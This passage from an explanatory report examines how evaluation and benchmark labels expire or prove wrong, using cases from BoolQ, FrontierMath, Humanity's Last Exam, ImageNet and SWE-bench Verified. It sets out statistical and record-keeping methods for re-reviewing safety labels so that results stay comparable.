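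A mismatch doesn't prove that an answer expired, either. The recorded answer may have been wrong from the start, or the search may have returned a wrong one. When people checked 105 of the search results, they judged 89.5% accurate. Even if no answer had changed, that error rate could produce a drift score of about 10%. To separate the causes, the researchers would have to find out what was true when each benchmark's creators recorded the answer.

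Updating the answers can also change how models rank. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Ministral-8B ranked seventh of eight models against the recorded answers and third against the current ones, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from second to fourth. Some models give more recent facts than others, so scoring against outdated answers favours the models that give older facts.

BoolQ also shows that a label can be out of date for one use and still correct for another. Each question comes with a passage, and the dataset's creators meant people to answer from it. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answers more often than the recorded ones, by 4.4 points. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, the model matched the recorded answers more often, by 14.9 points. They interpret this as outdated text misleading the model. But if the task is to report what the passage states, the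 recorded answer is still correct and the model was right to give it.

### How fast do answers expire?

The simplest model of expiry assumes that answers change at a constant rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the share that still holds after $t$ years is

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

If answers expire at a continuous rate of 10% per year, about 74% ($e^{-0.3}$) still hold after three years, and half have expired after about seven years.

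No single rate of expiry fits all the benchmarks. If we treat all of the reported drift as expiry since publication, the share of time-sensitive answers that changed per year was about 6% for TriviaQA over eight years, 15% for TruthfulQA over three and 17% for SelfAware over two. Part of the difference is probably an artefact. Search errors add the same amount of apparent drift however little time has passed, so they inflate the annual rate most for recent benchmarks. SelfAware also took questions from older datasets, so some of its answers had been ageing for years before it was published.

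Even without such errors, a mixture of fast- and slow-changing facts would produce this pattern. Answers that change quickly expire early, so those that remain are mostly stable. The table compares a constant rate of 10%, a mixture whose average rate starts at 10%, and a single policy change.

| Time since the judgement | All answers change at 10% per year | Half change at 18%, half at 2% | One policy change after two years reverses a fifth of labels |
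|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% still hold | 91% | 100% |
| 3 years | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 years | 37% | 49% | 80% |

In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from within an hour to never. A team could use such classes to decide when to recheck each answer, instead of rechecking them all on the same schedule.

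They classified 1,121 of the questions, or 28%, as having answers whose rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes daily during the Games but not between them, so anyone who assumed a constant rate would check that answer far too often in most years and far too rarely during the Games.

However, these classes are language models' estimates, not records of when answers actually changed. The researchers asked one model to classify each question 13 times and treated any variation as a sign that the rate depends on context, but some of that variation could be the model's uncertainty. In a check of 240 questions, the majority view of three people matched the assigned class 76% of the time. Other language models did much worse when given only the question, and the best of them chose the right class 52% of the time. For questions whose rate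 depends on circumstances, the researchers gave this model two descriptions that called for different classes, and at best it got both right in 15% of cases. So models can help to rank answers by how soon they need checking, but they aren't reliable enough to set exact dates.

Policy changes make labels expire in steps rather than at a steady rate. When a new rule takes effect, every label that depended on the old wording expires at once, while the rest remain valid regardless of age. If a team discounted labels by age, it would trust a recent but reversed label too much and an old but unaffected one too little. A policy can also return to an earlier version, which would make the old labels valid again. For policy changes, the rubric version and the reason for the label are therefore better guides than the date alone.

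### A search benchmark rebuilt after a year

Relevance labels can expire when the documents they refer to disappear. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Still Fresh?* using FreshStack, which tests how well search systems find documents that answer programmers' questions. They took 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, and collected the contents of ten related software projects as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025.

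LangChain's main collection shrank from 11,037 pieces of text to 3,628, and its share of all relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. Yet the researchers' automated grader found support in the 2025 documents for all but one of the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions. Much of the relevant material now came from other projects, such as LlamaIndex, a competitor. For one question about an import error, the number of relevant documents rose from 12 to 26.

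Fourteen search systems kept much the same ranking. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of the 91 pairs of systems that stayed in the same order minus the share that swapped.

| What the score measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the first 50 results | 0.978 | 1 |
| Relevance and variety of the first 10 results | 0.846 | 7 |
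| Key facts covered by the first 20 results | 0.692 | 14 |

This is good evidence that a benchmark can keep its ranking through a large change in the documents. It doesn't show that the old labels still worked, because Kuissi and colleagues had the grader judge the 2025 documents afresh. Many of the 2024 labels would probably have pointed to files that no longer existed.

The key facts came from the original answers to questions asked in 2023 and 2024. A document may still support advice that programmers no longer follow, so finding support for an old answer doesn't show that the answer is still right. A language model did all the grading, and people might have judged some documents differently.

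The ranking probably held because the reorganisation affected all the search systems in roughly the same way. The outdated answers in BoolQ affected some language models more than others, and their ranking changed.

### Errors that were there from the start

The right answer to a fixed mathematics problem doesn't change, so when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it was fixing mistakes rather than outdated answers. There were surprisingly many. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) had estimated the error rate from second reviews of a random sample, but later estimates were much higher.

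| Date | Share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 10% | A deliberately cautious assumption, against an estimate of 7% at release |
| May 2026 | About a third | Flags from an AI-assisted review, before a full human check |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

The May figure comes from a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, where staff called the flagged errors fatal and thought most of the flags were valid. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. If the error rate was about the same in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. They were expert mathematicians, but reading a solution and finding it plausible is very different from checking a problem that takes days to solve.

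The low estimates also affected what people concluded from the scores. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the main problems at least once. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to 70% at most, allowed 10% for errors, and inferred that models could not solve about 20% of the problems. It later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in that part of the test, which equals the entire unsolved share, so some problems that had seemed too hard probably had a faulty question or answer. The faulty problems weren't necessarily the unsolved ones, though, because models sometimes solve a faulty problem. Several had given the right answer to one public problem whose question contained an error.

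Correcting errors can require rerunning models as well as regrading their stored answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI could regrade stored answers where the grader was at fault, but another problem had a faulty statement, so the models had been given the wrong question. Staff reran every model that had scored above 10% on the hardest tier. The rest kept their old results, which saved money but could leave a few of their scores one problem too low.

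Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) is the only source that gives scores from both before and after the June correction. It is a weak source, a consultancy's article that combines figures from several places. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems.

That explanation only just fits the numbers. Before the correction, GPT-5.5's 35% was 17 of 48 private problems. Epoch AI then removed 7 problems and corrected 12. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 correct answers and went from wrong to right on all 12 corrected problems, it would score 29 out of 41, or 71%. That seems unlikely, so some of the rise probably came from different settings or chance variation between runs.

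Digital Applied also reports, citing Epoch AI, that all scores rose while the ranking stayed similar, as we'd expect if errors fell on problems at random. If 38% of problems (the share corrected or removed in the hardest tier) were impossible to get right as marked, models that could really solve 90% and 60% would score 56% and 37%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 19. Such errors would affect a safety decision that depends on whether a model has passed a fixed threshold much more than they would affect a ranking.

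### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The people who ran FrontierMath found and accepted its errors. The answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects, are more contested. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and a group of experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers to 321 text-only questions and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

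Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the test, later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, which rose to 25% in a setting closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute therefore seems to come from how the two groups decided that an answer was wrong, which a single error rate doesn't show. FutureHouse's figure would be 50% if answers that depend on interpretation also counted as errors. These figures apply only to the audited questions, which make up 13% of the test.

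Expiry can't explain many of the contradicted answers. The test appeared in January 2025 and the audit in July, so even if a tenth of the answers changed every year, only about 5% would have expired by then. Most of the contradicted answers must have conflicted with the literature from the start, unless the auditors misread it.

The wrong answers more likely come from how the makers built the test. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The makers also selected questions that leading models failed, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question if the recorded answer is wrong.

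Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong answer, and models fail all of these but only 10% of the sound ones. If the makers keep only the questions that models fail, then out of 1,000 they would keep 50 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so about a third of the finished test would be faulty. Similarly, when a safety team builds a test from the cases on which its automated grader and its reviewers disagree, the test can contain a higher proportion of reviewer mistakes than the original data did.

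## How can old judgements be revised so that results stay comparable?

Changing an old label changes every result calculated from it. If a team overwrites the label, nobody can later explain why the same data gave one rate in April and another in June, or work out whether a release decision was reasonable given what the team knew at the time. An append-only record avoids this because people can add entries but never edit or delete them.

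### A record in which nothing is overwritten

Each revision in an append-only record is a new entry with its own label, reason, author and date. The old entry stays, even if it was wrong. A re-review that confirms the old label gets an entry too. Otherwise a label that three people have checked looks the same as one that nobody has rechecked.

Each entry needs both the date from which the label holds and the date someone entered it. Database designers call such a record bitemporal.

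Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 April after reviewing three transcripts, each judged by one person. By mid-May, the record has five entries.

| Entry | Transcript | Label | Holds from | Entered on | Author | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | Safe | 9 March | 9 March | C | Ordinary reset instructions |
| 2 | Battle scene | Harmful | 9 March | 9 March | A | Extreme gore |
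| 3 | Bleach storage | Safe | 9 March | 9 March | B | Standard household advice |
| 4 | Router | Harmful | 9 March | 14 April | B | C had not seen the turn about the former partner |
| 5 | Battle scene | Safe | 1 May | 10 May | A | New rubric allows gore in history lessons |

Entry 4 corrects a mistaken label, so it applies from 9 March. Entry 5 replaces an expired label, so it applies only from 1 May, when the new rubric took effect.

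To reconstruct what the team believed on a given day, we ignore every entry that was made after that day or has a "holds from" date after it. Of the entries left for each transcript, we take the one with the latest "holds from" date. If two share that date, we take the one entered later.

| Question | Router | Battle scene | Bleach storage | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the team believe on 1 April? | Safe | Harmful | Safe | 1 |
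| What was true on 1 April, as far as the team knows in mid-May? | Harmful | Harmful | Safe | 2 |
| What holds in mid-May? | Harmful | Safe | Safe | 1 |

The first row is the fair basis for judging the people who approved the release. An auditor who saw only the current labels would find a harmful router transcript and might conclude that the approvers had ignored it. The first and last rows also have the same total, but a different transcript is labelled harmful in each, so a team that stored only totals would not notice the change.

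The gap between the two dates shows that, for nine days in May, the record still listed the battle scene as harmful even though the new rubric allowed it.

### What should trigger a re-review?

A change to the rubric is the clearest trigger for revising old judgements. The team can search the recorded reasons for any that depend on the changed wording. It has to search the safe labels as well as the harmful ones, because a new rule can ban outputs that the old one allowed.

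A failed check on anchor items (old outputs mixed into new batches) suggests a problem with a particular reviewer or period rather than with a rule. If one reviewer's labels have shifted, the team can re-review that person's work back to the last check they passed.

An appeal is a request from someone who thinks a label is wrong, such as the engineer whose model received it. Appeals uncover mistakes with little extra work, since the person appealing has already looked closely at the case. But engineers have little reason to appeal a "safe" label that their model received by mistake.

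Finally, a decision may depend on a few labels. Suppose a developer delays release if more than 5% of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. If reviewers labelled 90 transcripts harmful, 40 of those labels would have to change to reverse the decision. If they labelled 52 harmful, changing two would be enough, so the developer should have the labels checked again.

### The bias in checking only surprising results

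The revised count depends on which labels the team reviews again. If it reviews only the 52 transcripts labelled harmful and overturns 5, the count falls to 47 and the release goes ahead. But if 1% of the 948 transcripts labelled safe are actually harmful, the review misses about 9 harmful transcripts, and the true count is about 56.

Medical researchers face the same problem when two diagnostic tests disagree. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test and an established one disagreed on 86 results. The researchers ran a third test on those specimens, and it matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. They did not reclassify any results. Doing so would have reduced the disagreements from 86 to 31 and could only have raised the new test's score, because they did not retest specimens on which the first two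 tests agreed, where both may have been wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes the follow-up of disagreements but calculates the test's performance from the original results.

A large test of this bias comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so researchers can count how many wrong labels a given way of choosing images would find. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong according to the original labels. By the more recent relabelling, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

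Checking surprising failures finds mistakes efficiently but gives a very poor estimate of how many there are. It also leaves most of them uncorrected, since Guo's figures imply that those 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

A team can also bias its results by adding newly found answers without removing wrong old ones, which can raise a model's score but never lower it. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed. When he accepted both the old and the newly found answers, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the newly found answers, on the images that had one, it rose by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter method, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost it for 13% of its former successes, where the old answers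 named objects that weren't in the picture.

### Revising 5,000 labels from a sample of 400

Re-reviewing a random sample of both the harmful and the safe labels avoids this bias. Suppose a team has 5,000 old labels, 400 (8%) harmful and 4,600 safe, and can re-review only 400 of them after the rubric changes. It draws 200 at random from each group. Reviewers using the new rubric judge as harmful 150 of the 200 items previously labelled harmful and 6 of the 200 previously labelled safe.

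Let $W$ be each group's share of all labels and $p$ the share of its sample that reviewers now judge harmful. The revised rate is

$$\hat p = W_h p_h + W_s p_s = 0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.03 = 0.0876$$

or about 8.8%. With samples of $n_h$ and $n_s$, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}+\frac{W_s^2\,p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}} = 1.96\sqrt{0.000006 + 0.000123} \approx 0.022$$

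or about 2.2 percentage points.

| Old label | Number of labels | Judged harmful in the sample | Contribution to the revised rate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 150 of 200 | 6.0 points | 5% |
| Safe | 4,600 | 6 of 200 | 2.8 points | 95% |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels recorded as safe, because each one in the sample stands for 23 labels, while each harmful one stands for 2. If reviewers had found 7 harmful outputs among the sampled safe labels instead of 6, the revised rate would have risen by almost half a percentage point. Finding one more harmful output among the sampled harmful labels would have raised it by 0.04 percentage points.

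The team should therefore put any extra effort into re-reviewing safe labels, even though they are tedious to read. Re-reviewing the other 200 harmful labels would leave the margin at 2.2 points, while re-reviewing another 200 safe ones would cut it to 1.6. With only 400 reviews in total, a split of 70 harmful and 330 safe would have given a margin of 1.9.

The revised rate is close to the old one, even though the sample suggests that about 100 of the 400 harmful labels would become safe and about 138 of the 4,600 safe ones would become harmful. If the team had sampled only the harmful labels, it would have estimated a rate of 6% and concluded that the new rubric was more lenient. If it had replaced only the 56 sampled labels that changed and recounted all 5,000, it would have got 7.1%, which is not the rate under either rubric.

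*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses an estimator from this family, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934, and states the main condition that auditors must sample every group with a known probability above zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains what random selection adds by showing what the audited labels establish without it. Here the team has 156 harmful and 244 safe labels under the new rubric, and none for the other 4,600 outputs. Those labels alone are compatible with any harmful rate from 3.1% to 95.1%. We can narrow this range to a few percentage points only because the sample was chosen at random, so a team that picks "typical" cases by hand can't use the formula.

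Even when the sample is random, the margin of 2.2 points is only approximate, because a count of 6 is small. An interval better suited to small counts runs from about 7.2% to 11.9%, so the true rate could be further above the estimate than below it. The new reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 3% of safe outputs, we'd expect about 6 flags in 200 even if none of the outputs was harmful. A second person should judge all 200 outputs, since rechecking just the 6 flagged ones could lower the count but not raise it.

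The formula also assumes that the team fixed the sample size in advance. A team that recalculates after every batch and stops as soon as the rate falls below its threshold will too often stop because of a lucky run. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proposes ATLAS, a method that calculates intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops. It also predicts which labels experts are likely to correct and uses those predictions to choose what they check next. In the paper's experiments, ATLAS usually reached the desired precision with substantially fewer checks than other methods offering the same guarantee.

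### Comparing models judged under different rubrics

Suppose a developer reported that 6% of model A's outputs were harmful under rubric 1 and, a year later, that 8% of model B's were harmful under rubric 2. B's rate may be higher only because rubric 2 defines harm more broadly.

The team draws 400 random outputs from each model's test, mixes them, and removes the model names, dates and old labels. Different people then judge each output under the two rubrics, so that nobody is influenced by remembering their first answer. Each reviewer should apply rubric 1 to half of their outputs and rubric 2 to the other half, because otherwise one strict reviewer could make a rubric look stricter than it is.

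| Model | Published rate | Shared sample, rubric 1 | Shared sample, rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% (rubric 1) | 6.5% | 10% |
| B | 8% (rubric 2) | 5% | 8% |

In this invented result, B does better than A under either rubric, although the published figures made A look better. A's published rate is also close to its new rate under rubric 1, which is some reassurance that the reviewers haven't changed much since.

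The sample measures the effect of the rubric more precisely than the difference between the models. Suppose that under rubric 2, 16 of A's outputs change from safe to harmful and 2 change the other way. The net change is 14 outputs out of 400, or 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The difference between A and B under rubric 2 is 2 points, but its margin is about 4 because it compares two separate sets of outputs. The team can therefore say that rubric 2 is stricter, but not that B is safer. It would need about 1,600 outputs from each model to reduce that margin to 2 points.

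A rubric change can affect models differently, so re-reviewing only one model's outputs or multiplying every old score by a single conversion factor may not be enough. If the new rubric allows violent fiction, the score of a model that writes a lot of it will rise more than the score of one that refuses. Scoring a sample of each model's outputs under both rubrics reveals this difference.

The team should then publish the original scores next to the revised ones, with the rubric version for each. Guo recommends the same for corrected benchmarks. Publishing both lets readers connect the revised scores to earlier reports and see that the originals were corrected.

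### Relabelling ImageNet

The more recent relabelling of ImageNet, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to keep to one set of instructions. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images, listing every category they saw and drawing a box around each object. The original labels name only one category per image, but a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

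The researchers had studied ImageNet's faults and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but they couldn't. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings. Whether a distant car got labelled then depended on how hard the annotator looked. The researchers changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing.

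Other questions came up in the annotators' group chat, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team added tags for toys and drawings, reflections, crowds and objects recognisable only by reading text. It also gave the same images to several annotators without telling them, and comparing their answers exposed further cases that the guidelines didn't cover. Anyone who fell below the expected standard received feedback and had to revisit their earlier work.

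Volkov and colleagues changed their guidelines midway, so the early labels followed different rules from the late ones. They began a second pass, in which annotators revisit finished images under the final guidelines, but it was still under way when they published their results. Some of the published figures therefore still reflect the original instruction to label everything, which was later abandoned. For example, 33.3% of images have several categories, well above the 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier relabelling projects, and the researchers attribute the difference to that instruction.

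They reported old and new scores for the same 48,114 images, leaving out those with no valid category.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 points |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 points |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.1 points |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are general-purpose models, while EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's own training labels. The researchers take this as evidence that models which rely less on such training are more sensitive to label quality. That is plausible, because a model trained on ImageNet can also learn its labelling habits, including the bad ones. But the scoring rule changed along with the labels. A model is now right if it names any of the listed categories, so a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse has more accepted answers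 than before. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the new scores aren't directly comparable with a decade of single-label results, and they also tested models on cropped images that each contain one labelled object.

Scores also depend on how images without a valid category are treated. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on 625 of the categories, counted any answer to such an image as correct. These images made up 4.3% of the total, so a model that had failed all of them would have gained 4.3 percentage points without getting better at recognising images. The later paper avoids this by leaving them out.

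### Does a model's answer help reviewers or steer them?

Kisel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help people check their labels. They asked the annotators to recheck the 2,972 images whose new labels did not include the original one. For each image, annotators saw four answers in random order, without their sources: the original label, the new label, and the answers of two models, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

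GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the team's new label on about half of these images (roughly 1,500). The table shows what annotators did with them. The researchers published some of the percentages in it, and the rest are calculated from their totals.

| Annotators' decision on disputed images | New label had one category | New label had several |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
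| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept at least part of the new label and didn't add GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or in combination, in about half of the disputed cases. That is a high rate for labels that trained people had already produced with care, but it applies only to the hardest images. The adopted answers affected about 2.5% of all the images the team had relabelled by then.

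The experiment can't establish that the annotators had been wrong half the time and the model had corrected them, because nobody re-reviewed the same images without the model's answer. Some labels would have changed anyway. When one category was involved, annotators rejected both the team's label and GPT-4o's answer in one case in six, so a second look alone, or the other answers on the screen, must have changed some minds. Hiding the sources prevented people from deferring to a famous model, but a plausible suggestion could still have influenced them.

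People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who marked the themes in quotes from community discussions. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

When people worked alone, their majority label matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions. When they saw the suggestions, it matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of suggestions that all five people agreed with rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted. The number of quotes assigned to one theme, basing a vaccine decision on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time.

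GPT-4's measured performance also improved, although its answers were the same. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are right, was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might be harder to sway. The people working alone weren't necessarily right either. But unlike the ImageNet test, this experiment had a comparison group, and it is good evidence that a label someone "checked" after seeing a model's answer is not an independent human judgement.

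Something similar may have happened with ImageNet. GPT-4o's accuracy on the re-reviewed images rose from about 34% to 55% after the second look. These images are about a tenth of those relabelled, so the rise would add roughly 2 points to its overall score. Part of the gain is probably deserved, but there is no way to tell how much. In the later project's second pass, annators see a model's suggestion as a dashed box and can accept it with a click, much like the highlighted labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Volkov and colleagues warn that suggestions may nudge annotators, but conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone.

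Letting models choose which items people check can also distort a re-review. Guo had one annotator label 200 images from ImageNet-A, another benchmark of hard images, without seeing any model's answer. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 14 had wrong labels. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both judged the label wrong in only one of those 14 cases. A team that re-reviewed only what both models flagged would have missed 13 errors and might have concluded that the test had few wrong labels. The same two models caught about two-thirds of the errors among images that many classifiers had failed, so their performance on one set of items is a poor guide to their performance on another.

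A safer procedure is to have the reviewer judge the item and save that label before seeing the model's answer, then save a second label if the answer changes their mind. In an append-only record, this adds one extra entry. The team can then count how often reviewers changed a label after seeing the model's answer, and have a third person judge a sample of the changes without knowing which label came first. The team should also never use the second set of labels to score the model that supplied the answers, or a closely related model.

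### Relabel everything, relabel a part or retire the test

For the 5,000 old labels above, suppose that each re-review takes five minutes.

| Option | Reviewing time | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 417 hours | Every item, with a label under the new rubric | Time, and any old result whose outputs the team didn't keep |
| Relabel a random sample of 400 | 33 hours | The overall rate, within about 2 points | Up-to-date labels on the other 4,600 items |
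| Relabel only the affected items | Depends on how well the team recorded reasons | Labels that the change didn't touch | Any errors outside the chosen items |
| Retire the test | None, apart from building a new one | The old scores as a historical record | A continuous trend |

The random sample is usually the best place to start. If it shows that few labels have changed and the result is far from any threshold, the team can report the revised rate and stop. The sample isn't enough if people rely on individual labels, for example to train an automated grader or to decide which test questions to keep.

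Relabelling only the affected items works well when records show which items those are, but relabelling a part chosen for convenience can give misleading results. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals because non-experts find them hard to identify. In the part they relabelled, 13.8% of the original labels were wrong or had no valid category, compared with 12.1% when the team later covered the whole set. The lower rate may reflect missed errors in the wildlife labels, because the annotators in the full relabelling weren't wildlife experts. An expert had earlier checked 159 images of weasels and their relatives and found that about 30% of the original labels were wrong. A team that relabels part of a set should add a random sample of the rest, reviewed by people who know the subject.

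Full relabelling is the most thorough option, but it doesn't produce a final answer key. According to Guo, the two relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of images, a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can complete annotation on this scale in one pass, and invite the public to send corrections. Inviting corrections is sensible as long as each one creates a dated version. If the labels change continuously, results from two papers that used the test a month apart may not be comparable.

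Retiring a test makes sense when corrections can't make it measure what it was meant to, as OpenAI concluded about the coding test SWE-bench Verified. A team can keep results somewhat comparable by running several models on both the old test and its replacement before retiring the old one. Without that overlap, a fall in the rate of harmful outputs after the switch could come from a safer model or an easier test.

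## What did repeated human review of the SWE-bench coding tests show?

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. Since 2024, several teams have had people review its tasks or the solutions that models wrote for them. One team estimated that about 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, while another found faults in 59.4% of those it checked. Much of that gap comes from which tasks each team checked.

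Each task starts with a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Software then runs hidden tests. Some check that the patch fixes the bug, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if the patch passes every test.

The tests come from the programmers who originally fixed each bug, so passing them sometimes requires details that are missing from the bug report. In one task from the scikit-learn project, the bug report describes a "copy" setting that has no effect, but the tests require a warning with the exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI used SWE-bench scores to help assess how well its models could act autonomously, so unfair tests could make a model look less capable, and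 therefore less risky, than it was.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers who knew Python screened 1,699 of the tasks. To take part, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the bug report was too vague and, separately, on whether the tests would reject valid solutions.

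OpenAI went by the most severe of the three labels, removing a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI acknowledged that this rule probably removed too many tasks, but accepted that to be more confident in the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and didn't just make the set easier.

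### How many faulty tasks remained?

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a June 2025 report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

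In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a much higher figure, with serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
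| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the report never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour that the report leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | The tests cover three bugs, but the report describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | – |

These add up to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If the engineers were right, at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty.

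The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The error rate among the ImageNet images that every classifier failed has the same limitation. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were faulty, 297 would be faulty and 203 sound. The best model at the time solved 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, so it would have had to pass at least 201 of the faulty ones. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI calls the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

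The audit doesn't set an upper limit on the number of faulty tasks either, because the engineers didn't review the other 362. If 5% of those were faulty too, the total would be 100 tasks, or 20%. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those. Reviewing a random sample of the 362 would have addressed both problems.

In Epoch AI's review, Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the tasks they checked, while OpenAI found faults in 59.4%. Selection doesn't explain the gap, because Brand and Denain checked tasks that none of the five best systems could solve, and we'd expect those to have a higher share of faults. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 50% for Epoch AI and 51% to 67% for OpenAI. Brand and Denain weren't lenient, since they counted a task as faulty because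 its report mentions negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes.

The number of reviewers is a more likely reason, because any one of at least six engineers could flag a task in OpenAI's audit. A second team did recheck each flag, however. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page but still quotes the estimate of 5% to 10% there.

### Why three reviewers missed them

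The bug reports and tests did not change between 2024 and 2026, so the labels on the 82 tasks were not out of date. Either the 2024 reviewers made mistakes or they applied a different threshold from the 2026 engineers. A task passed the 2024 screening if all three reviewers rated it 0 or 1, and the 2026 engineers may have considered some of the problems rated 1 serious. OpenAI published the 2024 labels, so comparing them with the list of 82 tasks would show how many had received a 1.

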